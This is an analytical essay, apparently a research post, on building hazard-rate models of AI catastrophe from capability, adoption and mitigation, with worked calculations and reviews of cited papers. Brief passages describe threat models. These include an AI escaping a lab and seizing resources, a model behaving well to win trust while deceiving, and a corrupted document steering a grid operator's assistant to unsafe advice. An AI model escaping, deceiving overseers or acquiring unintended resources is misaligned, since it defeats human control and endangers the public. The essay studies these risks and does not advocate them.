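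This argument is about whether a loss of control happens, but a risk model also has to include when. Any constant hazard above zero, if it continues forever, makes a catastrophe practically certain. At one in ten thousand a year, though, the risk over a century is only about 1 percent. The argument is a reason to include depth in the model, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the hazard rate.

A modeller could build depth into the adoption level by adding up sectors:

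D(t) = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ(t) · dᵢ(t)

For each sector i, b is the breadth of AI use (the share of organisations that use it), d is the depth of that use from 0 to 1, and w is the sector's weight in a possible catastrophe, with weights summing to 1. Suppose office work has a weight of 0.1, a breadth of 25 percent and a depth of 0.2, while critical systems have a weight of 0.9, a breadth of 10 percent and a depth of 0.1. The adoption level is then 0.014. Doubling the breadth of office use raises it to 0.019. If operators of critical systems instead raise the depth from 0.1 to 0.5, it reaches 0.050, even though the share of organisations using AI doesn't change. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because surveys rarely cover what an AI system may do without approval.

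### Will slow adoption limit the risk?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that adoption will be slow where it matters most. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which they say takes decades.

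Their evidence on safety-critical uses starts with about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

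Organisations also change slowly when safety isn't the obstacle. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Executives more recently reported 1.5 hours of use a week, which is close to the top of that range.

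Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system has to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gives it a major one. No one would let a robot run a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. If they are right, D(t) stays low in dangerous settings long after C(t) has risen, and regulators have time to respond.

Organisations don't always wait for proof. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write that operators are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than methods for assuring their safety are maturing. Some of this use is unapproved, so management may not know about it. In the Census data, workers used generative AI in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, which suggests that counting only official adoption misses some use. Adoption is also 2.3 points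 higher than firms predicted six months earlier, according to Lichtenberg.

A good record in minor roles is also weak evidence if a system behaves well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. That may work, but the argument then depends on detection keeping up with capability as well as on slow adoption.

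The essay excludes military AI, which Stix and colleagues list among the high-stakes contexts. An army at war has strong reasons to shorten the trial period, and a civilian safety regulator may have no say.

The adoption data mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about hospitals, banks and factories, where AI use is spreading quickly but is still shallow. Their argument is much weaker for an organisation that builds its own AI, understands it better than any customer and needs no outside approval to use it.

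### Danger without adoption

AI companies are organisations of this kind. They can use a model in their own research before anyone else has access to it, and a survey of businesses would then record at most one more user. In the compound model, D = 0 makes the hazard rate zero, however capable the AI is.

The same deployment could be very deep. A model that helps develop its successor may need to edit code, run experiments on large computing clusters and influence how the next model is trained. Stix and colleagues classify AI research and development as a high-stakes context, partly because AI that speeds up AI research could cause capability to grow explosively. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that such use is already substantial.

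To cause a catastrophe, a model in a laboratory would have to get out, obtain resources and overcome the defences of banks, power companies and governments. Someone who accepts the slow-diffusion argument could reply that such a model therefore has little power over the outside world, and these obstacles probably lower the hazard. They would eliminate the hazard only if they worked every time against a system that may be better at finding software flaws than the people who maintain the defences.

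A modeller could allow for internal use with a separate term:

λ(t) = [λint · Cint(t) + λext · C(t) · D(t)] · (1 − M(t))

Here λint is the hazard rate from internal use at full capability with no mitigation, λext is the corresponding rate from outside use at full adoption, and Cint is the capability of the best internal model. Cint should exceed C, since companies usually use a model internally before they release it. This version adds another parameter that nobody can estimate from data. A cruder option is to drop D(t), as Gan does; the worked example in a later section includes that case.

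The two terms also interact. A system that escaped from a laboratory would have more to exploit if AI agents already ran payment systems and power grids. It might also increase its own access. Stix and colleagues describe a path to vulnerability in which an AI system exploits security flaws to obtain resources that nobody meant to give it. In that case, D(t) would depend partly on C(t), and a curve fitted to the choices of businesses would leave out that dependence.

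Adoption can also reduce danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can exploit them. This kind of adoption is mitigation, but a model that measures hazard by the number of AI users would count it as added hazard.

### Dependence and the loss of skill

Adoption may also make a failure harder to recover from, because people forget how to do work that they have handed over. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with a pair of equations. With Q for human skill and D for the share of work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1, the first is:

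dQ/dt = α(Q + ε)(1 − Q)(1 − D) − βQD

People learn at rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and forget at rate β in proportion to the work they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn from almost nothing. In the second equation, delegation follows a logistic-type curve that climbs faster when AI is further ahead of human skill and when other people delegate more. Delegation therefore erodes skill, which encourages more delegation.

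In simulations, human skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, where 1 means the level of a human expert. Skill falls sharply at higher capabilities, settling at 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85 and at 0.16 when it is 0.90.

The evidence that skills fade is stronger than the evidence for this threshold. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than others on an exam taken without it. Students who had practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers did not score lower. In another study, after 19 experienced doctors had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it was 21 percent lower than before.

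However, the model has one adjustable forgetting rate for each such result, so it would have matched almost any decline. GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 according to the paper's conversion from test scores, partly because of its results in medical and legal exams. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a bar exam score reveals very little about the ability to practise law, and the same objection applies to this conversion.

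The paper also overstates how permanent the loss would be. It puts the recovery time from complete dependence at roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But if people stop using AI altogether, their skill in the first equation rises from zero to half its full level in about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of that time. Continued delegation is what keeps skill low in the model. This is still a serious problem for infrastructure, because a grid operator can't switch off its AI for several years while the staff relearn their jobs.

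Thapa and colleagues describe how such a failure might unfold. An attacker corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator accepts the advice because time is short and it looks routine. Other automated tools then reuse the false information, and the fault spreads to neighbouring systems. Staff who rarely work without the assistant would be less likely to notice the error and slower to restore power by hand.

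Because people lose skills over time, the hazard depends on how long they have relied on AI, which D(t) does not capture. Skill can keep falling for years after adoption levels off, so the danger can keep rising too. A model that uses only the current adoption level treats an economy that adopted AI last year the same as one that has relied on it for twenty years and has few people left who remember the manual procedures.

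## How is mitigation represented, and can it keep total risk below certainty?

The last factor in the compound risk model, 1 − M(t), is the share of the hazard that remains after mitigation. A modeller can hold M constant, let it rise to a limit below 1, or derive it from a growing stock of safety knowledge. These choices can give nearly the same risk over a few years but give very different risks over the long run. A catastrophe is eventually certain if capability and adoption stay high, the danger continues, and M levels off below 1.

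### Three forms of the mitigation term

The simplest way to represent mitigation is as a constant. With M = 0.8, the hazard is always a fifth of what it would be without safety work. This assumes that further research has no effect and that measures developed for today's models protect equally well against every later one.

A modeller who expects safety work to improve but never to become perfect can use a curve that rises to a limit:

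M(t) = Mmax(1 − e^(−bt))

Each year of work closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between M and Mmax, so each year adds less than the one before. Near Mmax, more work adds almost nothing. Old work keeps its full value against newer models.

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this shape for spending instead of time:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

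δ₀ is the probability of extinction without any spending, x is the share of GDP spent on safety, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is 0.5. The model's optimal spending, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, lowers the risk to 0.67 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) argues that efforts to prevent harm and efforts to repair it depend on the same fallible bottlenecks, which more work may never remove. This is a reason to expect the limit on mitigation, Mmax, to be somewhere below 1, but its exact value matters a great deal, because raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the remaining hazard.

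Gan instead treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, that scales the hazard by e^(−S). In the compound model, this means M = 1 − e^(−S). Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard, so successive additions of that size raise M from 0 to 50, 75 and 87.5 percent, with no ceiling below 100 percent. In Gan's baseline, knowledge from early models applies fully to later ones.

The table shows how much of the hazard remains under each form. The constant is 0.8, the rising curve has a limit of 0.8 and b = 0.125 a year, and the stock of knowledge grows by σ = 0.1 a year.

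| Year | Constant | Rising to a limit | Growing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 63% | 61% |
| 10 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| 20 | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 0.7% |

After five years, the rising curve, which has a limit, and the growing stock differ by only two percentage points. After 50 years, the hazard is 30 times as high with the curve as with the stock. Early success in safety research is therefore weak evidence about whether mitigation has a limit, just as early capability data cannot determine the ceiling of a logistic curve.

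### Why a constant residual hazard leads to certainty

Suppose that capability settles at C∞, adoption at D∞ and mitigation at M∞, which is below 1. The hazard then settles at

λ∞ = λmax · C∞ · D∞ · (1 − M∞)

Every factor is positive, so λ∞ is positive. Once the hazard rate levels off at λ∞, the cumulative hazard H grows by λ∞ every year without limit, so the total risk P = 1 − e^(−H) tends to 1.

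If the hazard without mitigation is 10 percent a year, M = 0.8 leaves 2 percent a year. Over 50 years, H is 0.02 × 50 = 1 and P is 63 percent. P rises to 86 percent over 100 years and 98 percent over 200. Better mitigation only delays this rise. With M = 0.98, P reaches 63 percent after 500 years.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the general condition that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. Halting technological progress does not meet this condition if some danger remains. They argue that if a shock returned the world to its state in 1924, the hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably occur.

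The result depends on the danger continuing. Jones models a risk that people face once, so a floor of 0.5 percent still leaves a 99.5 percent chance of survival. Gan's baseline counts hazard only until AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, on the assumption that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. Whether the danger ends can therefore matter more than the exact value of M, and modellers usually have to rely on judgment to decide whether it does.

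### How fast knowledge has to grow

Steady progress in safety can keep the total risk below certainty even if the danger never ends. Let λ be the hazard at the moment capability and adoption level off, after whatever mitigation people have achieved by then. If knowledge keeps growing at rate σ, the hazard t years later is λe^(−σt), and the cumulative hazard for all later time is

H = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−σt) dt = λ/σ

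If the hazard starts at λ = 2 percent a year and declines at a rate of σ = 0.1 a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.2 and the total risk P is about 18 percent over all future time. The hazard halves about every seven years, so 86 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the first two decades.

If the hazard before mitigation is still growing at a rate g, the total is finite only if knowledge outpaces that growth (σ > g), in which case it equals λ/(σ − g). With g = 0.05 in the same example, the risk rises to 33 percent.

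The formula also requires safety research to keep progressing forever. If progress stopped after 30 years, the hazard would stay at about 0.1 percent a year, which would add roughly 10 percent risk per century.

Progress might slow without stopping. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that alignment researchers (who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend) may solve the easiest problems first, so that risk falls quickly and then much more slowly. One way to represent this is S = ln(1 + t/10). Knowledge again grows at 0.1 a year at first, but the hazard takes 10 years to halve, then another 20 to halve again, then another 40.

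On this path the hazard still falls towards zero, but the cumulative hazard, 0.2 · ln(1 + t/10), grows without limit, so the risk tends to 100 percent. It reaches 38 percent after a century and 60 percent after a millennium. This path differs from the one that gives 18 percent only in how progress continues after the start.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the hazard might fall fast enough. In their model, it depends on technology, A, and on x, the share of possible consumption that people keep and do not give up for safety:

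δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. Technology raises the hazard, but it also makes people richer, so an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and a safe future matters more. If α is 1, β is 2 and people cut x by about 41 percent each time technology doubles, consumption still rises by 19 percent per doubling while the hazard falls by 29 percent. If technology also grows exponentially, the hazard shrinks exponentially and its total over time is finite.

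Under sensible policy, the hazard can therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they can afford more safety. But this function assumes that enough sacrifice can bring the hazard as close to zero as people like. If part of an ongoing danger cannot be removed, as in Jones's formula, wealth cannot prevent eventual catastrophe.

### The safety tax

All the forms so far make mitigation depend on time or effort, but a given amount of safety work may protect less well against a stronger model. The essay *Safety tax functions* considers the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to make a system safe, at each level of capability. It distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that grow with the technology. For example, fire-resistant materials also work in much larger buildings, but computer security needs constant effort because new infrastructure gives attackers new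 ways in.

One way to put this into a hazard model is

M = 1 − e^(−W/R(C))

W is the total safety work so far, and R(C) is the amount of work that cuts the hazard by a factor of e, to 37 percent of its unmitigated level, at capability C. For a problem with a lasting solution, R(C) levels off as capability grows, so further work keeps improving protection. For an ongoing problem, R(C) keeps rising. If W is 10 and R is 5, 14 percent of the hazard remains. If a new generation of models doubles R while W stays at 10, 37 percent remains, which is 2.7 times as much. M stays constant only if W grows in exact proportion to R(C). That is a demanding condition, even though a constant M looks like the simplest of the three forms.

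Gan represents the same problem as knowledge that loses value when capability advances. In a scenario with a 75 percent risk at full speed, a year-long pause at the start for safety research lowers the risk by 60 percentage points if all knowledge carries over to later models. If half the knowledge is lost by the end of the scenario, the pause lowers the risk by 44 points.

Continuing losses can also limit the stock. Suppose that each year researchers add 0.1 to S, but new models make 5 percent of existing knowledge obsolete. S then levels off at 0.1/0.05 = 2 and M at 86 percent, so the long-run risk again approaches certainty.

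*Safety tax functions* suggests that the tax will typically peak and then settle at a lower level as researchers find cheaper methods. If so, the average tax is a poor guide to the danger, because competing developers might pay a modest tax for years and then refuse to pay at the peak. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a formal model of this competition, finds that developers' response to cheaper computing power depends critically on how steeply safety costs rise with performance.

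Developers might not have to pay the safety tax on every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 0.5 percent of tasks cost ten times as much, the average cost rises by only 4.5 percent. This works to the extent that developers can recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand. If they miss tasks that account for a tenth of the hazard, M cannot exceed 0.9, even if the specialised agents are perfectly safe.

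### Can AI speed up safety research?

More capable AI could also raise σ by helping researchers and giving them more realistic systems to study. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this by making the productivity of safety research a function of capability. Higher productivity would be valuable because more computing power alone may add little. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

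If AI makes safety research much more productive, it may be better to wait for stronger models before pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and finds that the best strategy is often to reach high capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. There is less reason to wait in Gan's scenario. Even if the productivity of safety research triples over the 18 months, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge also fades, the best time moves to the ninth month, when a pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

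Waiting to deploy AGI leaves people exposed to any other dangers in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* combines a constant background risk of extinction with a deployment risk that falls exponentially as people wait. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the deployment risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, waiting improves the chance of long-run survival only until the deployment risk falls to about 1 percent.

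The same AI tools can speed up capability research, whose results are often easier to measure. A higher σ therefore does not guarantee a lower hazard, because g or R(C) may also rise. Some safety research also advances capability directly.

### How large is the effect?

As Gan points out, nobody has measured safety research in units of hazard. Jones's simulations reflect this ignorance by drawing φ from the whole range between 0 and 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even on very low estimates of it. But this figure is the value of complete safety, and doesn't show how much safety the money would buy.

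Guesses about productivity vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that a year of alignment research lowers existential risk by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50 percent. In hazard terms, this is initially a σ of about 0.03 a year. Gan's fitted yield is much higher, at about 1.03 a year, but it is for a period in which AI does much of the research. If each rate lasted forever, a residual hazard of 2 percent a year would lead to a total risk of about 50 percent at the lower rate and 2 percent at the higher.

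## How do the three parts combine into a hazard rate and a probability?

The compound risk model multiplies capability, adoption and the share of danger left after mitigation, then scales the product by λmax to get a hazard rate for each moment. Multiplying is the simplest way to combine the parts, but it is an assumption about how AI catastrophes happen. Other formulas give different risks from the same curves and can change which policy appears to help most.

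### A worked example over 20 years

The inputs to this example are invented. Capability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a midpoint in year 8. Adoption follows a saturating exponential with a rate of 0.1 a year. Mitigation always removes half of the hazard, and the hazard scale is 0.04 a year.

C(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 8)))

D(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

λ(t) = 0.04 · C(t) · D(t) · (1 − 0.5) = 0.02 · C(t) · D(t)

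In year 8, for instance, C is 0.5 and D is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.551. The hazard rate is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.551 = 0.0055, or 0.55 percent a year.

| Year | C | D | C · D | Hazard rate, per year | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.330 | 0.039 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.55% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0.881 | 0.699 | 0.616 | 1.23% | 4.7% |
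| 16 | 0.982 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 1.57% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 1.73% | 15.7% |

The cumulative hazard is 0.02 times the area under the curve of C · D. That area has no simple formula, but a reader can find it by cutting the curve into four-year strips and treating the top of each strip as a straight line. Each strip's area is then 4 times the average of the values at its two ends. Added together, the first and last values count half and the others count in full:

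4 × (0/2 + 0.039 + 0.275 + 0.616 + 0.784 + 0.863/2) = 8.58

Two-year strips give 8.57, and narrower ones settle at 8.56. The rest takes two lines:

H = 0.02 × 8.56 = 0.171

P = 1 − e^(−0.171) = 15.7 percent

The last column of the table uses narrower strips because four-year strips overstate the risk in the early years, when the curve bends upwards.

By year 8, capability is halfway to its ceiling and adoption is past halfway, yet the probability of a catastrophe so far is only 1.2 percent. About 93 percent of the 20-year cumulative hazard comes after that. Much of this delay comes from multiplying the capability and adoption fractions. In year 4, capability is at 12 percent of its maximum and adoption at 33 percent, but the hazard is at only 4 percent of its eventual level of 2 percent a year. Because the hazard never falls, the probability of a catastrophe approaches 100 percent over a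 long enough period.

### What multiplication assumes

Because the model multiplies the three factors, the hazard rate is zero if capability or adoption is zero, or if mitigation is perfect. This is doubtful for adoption, because a powerful AI system could be dangerous even while it remains inside its developer's laboratory.

Multiplying the three parts also means that the same proportional cut to any of them has the same effect. Halving capability throughout the 20 years halves H and lowers the risk from 15.7 to 8.2 percent. So does halving adoption, or halving the unmitigated share by raising M from 0.5 to 0.75. A regulator using this model can therefore choose between the three cuts only by comparing their costs.

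The formula also leaves out any influence of one factor on another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this can matter, using a hazard equal to technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor, x. If x shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of A, and A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If A instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard has no limit and that chance is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let a planner choose x in response to A, to balance safety against consumption. Faster technological growth then generally lowers the total risk, since richer people give up more for safety. The hazard is a product in both cases, and the conclusions are opposite because of the assumed link between A and x.

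Links between the factors also matter when the modeller is uncertain about their values. Suppose capability in one sector is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and so is adoption. Each averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. But the average of the product is 0.34 if high capability always comes with high adoption, and 0.16 if it always comes with low adoption. In a second sector, both factors are known to be 0.45, so the product is 0.20. Multiplying averages makes the first sector look more dangerous, but it is safer if its factors move in opposite directions.

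Risk analysts have argued before about whether to multiply the parts of a risk. US agencies have used the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identified problems that can make such methods a poor guide to where to spend money. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged that treating risk as "a function of" the same three parts is a "philosophically suitable framework". That wording does not commit anyone to multiplying them.

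Multiplying the factors is easier to justify when they are conditional probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote such a formula from earlier work: the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability of harm if someone does. The factors don't need to be independent, because each later factor is conditional on the one before it. But C = 0.5 is a position on a scale rather than a probability, so the same rule doesn't justify multiplying C by D.

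Counting attempts also leads to a product. Murray and colleagues calculate the frequency of successful attacks from the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten attackers who each try twice a year, with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt, produce a hazard of 0.02 a year. The number of attackers may itself depend on the chance of success, since more people would probably try if success were more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link.

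### Other formulas for the same curves

The next table keeps the curves, the mitigation and the hazard scale of the worked example and changes only how capability and adoption enter.

| What replaces C · D | Hazard rate in year 8 | Probability by year 8 | Probability by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C · D (the baseline) | 0.55% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| The smaller of C and D | 1.00% | 2.7% | 18.4% |
| C alone | 1.00% | 2.7% | 21.3% |
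| C² · D | 0.28% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| C³ · D | 0.14% | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| D, but only once C reaches 0.5 | 1.10% | 0% | 16.2% |
| D, but only once C reaches 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |

Taking the smaller of C and D treats the scarcer one as a bottleneck. Capability is the bottleneck from about week 10 until the middle of year 8, and adoption is the bottleneck after that. A 10 percent cut in capability in year 15 would lower the hazard by 10 percent in the baseline, but it would have no effect when the smaller value is used, because capability would still be higher than adoption.

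The minimum always gives at least as high a hazard as the product, because multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 never increases the result. The gap can widen as a modeller adds factors. Five factors of 0.8, for example, have a minimum of 0.8 but a product of 0.33. Under the product, splitting adoption into breadth and depth can therefore lower the estimated hazard even though nothing in the world has changed, unless the modeller raises λmax to compensate.

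Dropping adoption, as Gan does, gives the highest risk in the table, because the hazard no longer has to wait for AI to spread.

Raising C to a power makes sense if capability affects several stages of a catastrophe. If doubling C also doubles the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds, the hazard rises eightfold, as C³ implies. The exponent is an elasticity, so with an exponent of 3, a 1 percent rise in capability raises the hazard by about 3 percent. The exponent affects risk far more in the early years than over the whole period. Going from C to C³ cuts the eight-year risk by a factor of more than eight, but lowers the 20-year risk only from 15.7 to 12.9 percent.

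Whether a higher exponent lowers or raises the risk depends on where the modeller fixes the hazard. The table fixes it at full capability, so a higher exponent can only reduce the hazard before then. If the modeller instead fixes the hazard in year 4 at its baseline value of 0.08 percent a year, perhaps because that year has the best evidence, squaring C requires a hazard scale 8.4 times as high, and the 20-year risk becomes 72 percent instead of 14 percent. The exponent also depends on the capability index. Squaring an index and using an exponent of 1 gives the same hazard as using the original index with an exponent of 2.

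In threshold formulas, AI poses no catastrophic danger until it reaches a critical level. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, sets the loss at zero until a randomly varying quantity passes a critical value. Perrier leaves open what the quantity measures, but suggests computing power, the degree of agency or the intensity of attacks. Because the quantity fluctuates, the chance of an extreme loss is close to the chance of crossing the threshold. In the paper's working example, the dangerous state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it rises steeply but continuously from zero.

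A threshold at half of full capability gives almost the same 20-year risk as the baseline, but no danger in the first eight years. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 16.2 to 11.4 percent, so its position matters, and nobody knows where it is. If a modeller considers every position between 0 and 1 equally likely, a capability of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of being past the threshold. The expected hazard is then proportional to C, and the 20-year risk is about 15.7 percent, as in the baseline. Using plain C in the product can therefore represent either complete ignorance of where a sharp threshold lies or a belief that danger rises steadily.

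### The objection to a single product

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) objects to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in every case, because this hides differences between four causes of catastrophe: misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition. A misaligned AI system that acts on its own may need autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating and strategic skill. An AI system that someone misuses may need little autonomy, because that person supplies the purpose and much of the planning. The risk from organisational failure depends partly on how vulnerable the organisation is, and the risk from competition depends on the pressure to deploy. Capability, access and weak safeguards can matter in all four cases.

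If all the factors were multiplied together in a single product, a zero for any one of them would remove the danger from all four causes. Sienicki and Sienicki give counterexamples. An AI system might take one action with lasting consequences and then stop running, so catastrophe doesn't always require persistence. A system without access to tools can still do harm if people act on what it writes. Failures can also happen without a sophisticated strategy.

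They accept multiplication, but want a reason for it in each case. That seems right, and it leaves the three-factor model partly intact. Some AI capability is surely necessary for an AI catastrophe. Wide adoption is necessary for some kinds of catastrophe, such as the failure of infrastructure that depends on AI, but probably not for misuse by a small group that needs only one copy of a powerful model.

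As an illustration, Sienicki and Sienicki offer a smooth threshold with interactions between factors. With capability and adoption as its two inputs, it would be:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u = b₀ + b₁C + b₂D + b₁₂CD

The effect of the interaction coefficient, b₁₂, is hard to predict because the score flattens near 0 and 1. With b₀ = −4, b₁ = b₂ = 2 and b₁₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.02 when both factors are zero, 0.12 when one is at its maximum and 0.62 when both are, so the second factor adds much more than the first. With b₀ = 0 and the same b₁, b₂ and b₁₂, the scores are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99, so the second factor adds much less than the first.

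The score also never reaches zero, so if it replaced C · D in the worked example, the first set of coefficients would give a hazard of about 0.04 percent a year even in a world without AI. A modeller who thinks an outcome is impossible under some conditions has to add those conditions to the model separately. Sienicki and Sienicki have not estimated any of the coefficients, and they say their scores don't translate into probabilities. Their paper is therefore more useful as a criticism of the single product than as a replacement for it.

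### One hazard for each pathway

The usual repair is to give each pathway to catastrophe its own product and add the results:

λ(t) = Σ λⱼ · C(t)^αⱼ · D(t)^βⱼ · (1 − Mⱼ)

For pathway j, λⱼ is the hazard scale, Mⱼ is the mitigation, and αⱼ and βⱼ set how strongly the hazard depends on capability and adoption. An exponent of zero removes its factor, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. Gan partly separates the pathways by adding the danger of operating the current model to the danger of developing a stronger one. But a single mitigation factor multiplies both, so safety research reduces them in the same proportion.

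The example below uses the same capability and adoption curves as before, with M = 0.5 for every pathway and hazard scales that add up to 0.04 a year. The scales and exponents are again invented. The last three columns give the cumulative hazard over 20 years.

| Pathway | λⱼ | αⱼ | βⱼ | No change | Capability halved | Adoption halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a developer | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
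| Deliberate misuse | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Failure of infrastructure that relies on AI | 0.02 | 0 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| Total cumulative hazard | | | | 0.186 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| Probability of catastrophe | | | | 17.0% | 11.2% | 12.1% |

The total risk is close to the baseline's 15.7 percent, but the policies look less effective. Halving capability or adoption lowers the risk to 8.2 percent in the single product, but only to about 11 to 12 percent here, because each policy leaves at least one pathway untouched. In this example, halving capability lowers the risk slightly more than halving adoption. The order reverses when the smaller of C and D sets the hazard, with a risk of 11.3 percent after halving capability and 10.4 percent after halving adoption.

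Medical statisticians add hazards in the same way when patients can die of several causes. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) points out that the chance of dying of one cause also depends on the others. If a cancer drug had no effect on the cancer but increased deaths from heart disease, fewer patients would die of cancer because more would die of heart disease first. In the example, the three pathways would have probabilities of 4.9, 5.8 and 7.3 percent if each were the only danger. These add up to 18.0 percent, slightly more than the combined probability of 17.0 percent, because the model allows only one catastrophe.

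Adding the pathways' hazards agrees with the rule that Murray and colleagues use for alternative routes to the same harm. They multiply the chances that each independent route fails and subtract the result from 1. The chance that pathway j causes no catastrophe is e^(−Hⱼ), so multiplying these chances is equivalent to adding the cumulative hazards Hⱼ. Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of success only for steps that must all succeed, such as breaking into a computer system and then running malicious code on it.

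Routes that share a step cannot be treated as independent. Suppose two routes begin with the same break-in, which has a 50 percent chance of success, and each then has its own second step with a 50 percent chance. Each route has a 25 percent chance of success overall. Treating them as independent gives a 44 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 37.5 percent, because both routes fail if the break-in fails.

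Pathways can also make one another worse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition may weaken safeguards and that organisational failures may give AI systems more access. A plain sum leaves out these interactions, along with any pathway the modeller didn't think of. The standard remedy for missing pathways is an extra "leak" term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. With the term at zero, the sum underestimates the risk if an important pathway is missing and the other hazards are correct.

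The pathways may differ in how permanent the damage is, too. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the probability, Q, that humanity avoids every permanent loss if one happens:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) · (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual and irreversible loss of human influence. With a 17 percent chance of catastrophe and Q = 0.8, the first term is 3.4 percent. Q is a poor measure of progress on its own. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 80 of them. A policy that prevents 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the other 20 lowers Q from 80 to 67 percent, although it makes both kinds of catastrophe rarer.

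### The cost of extra parameters

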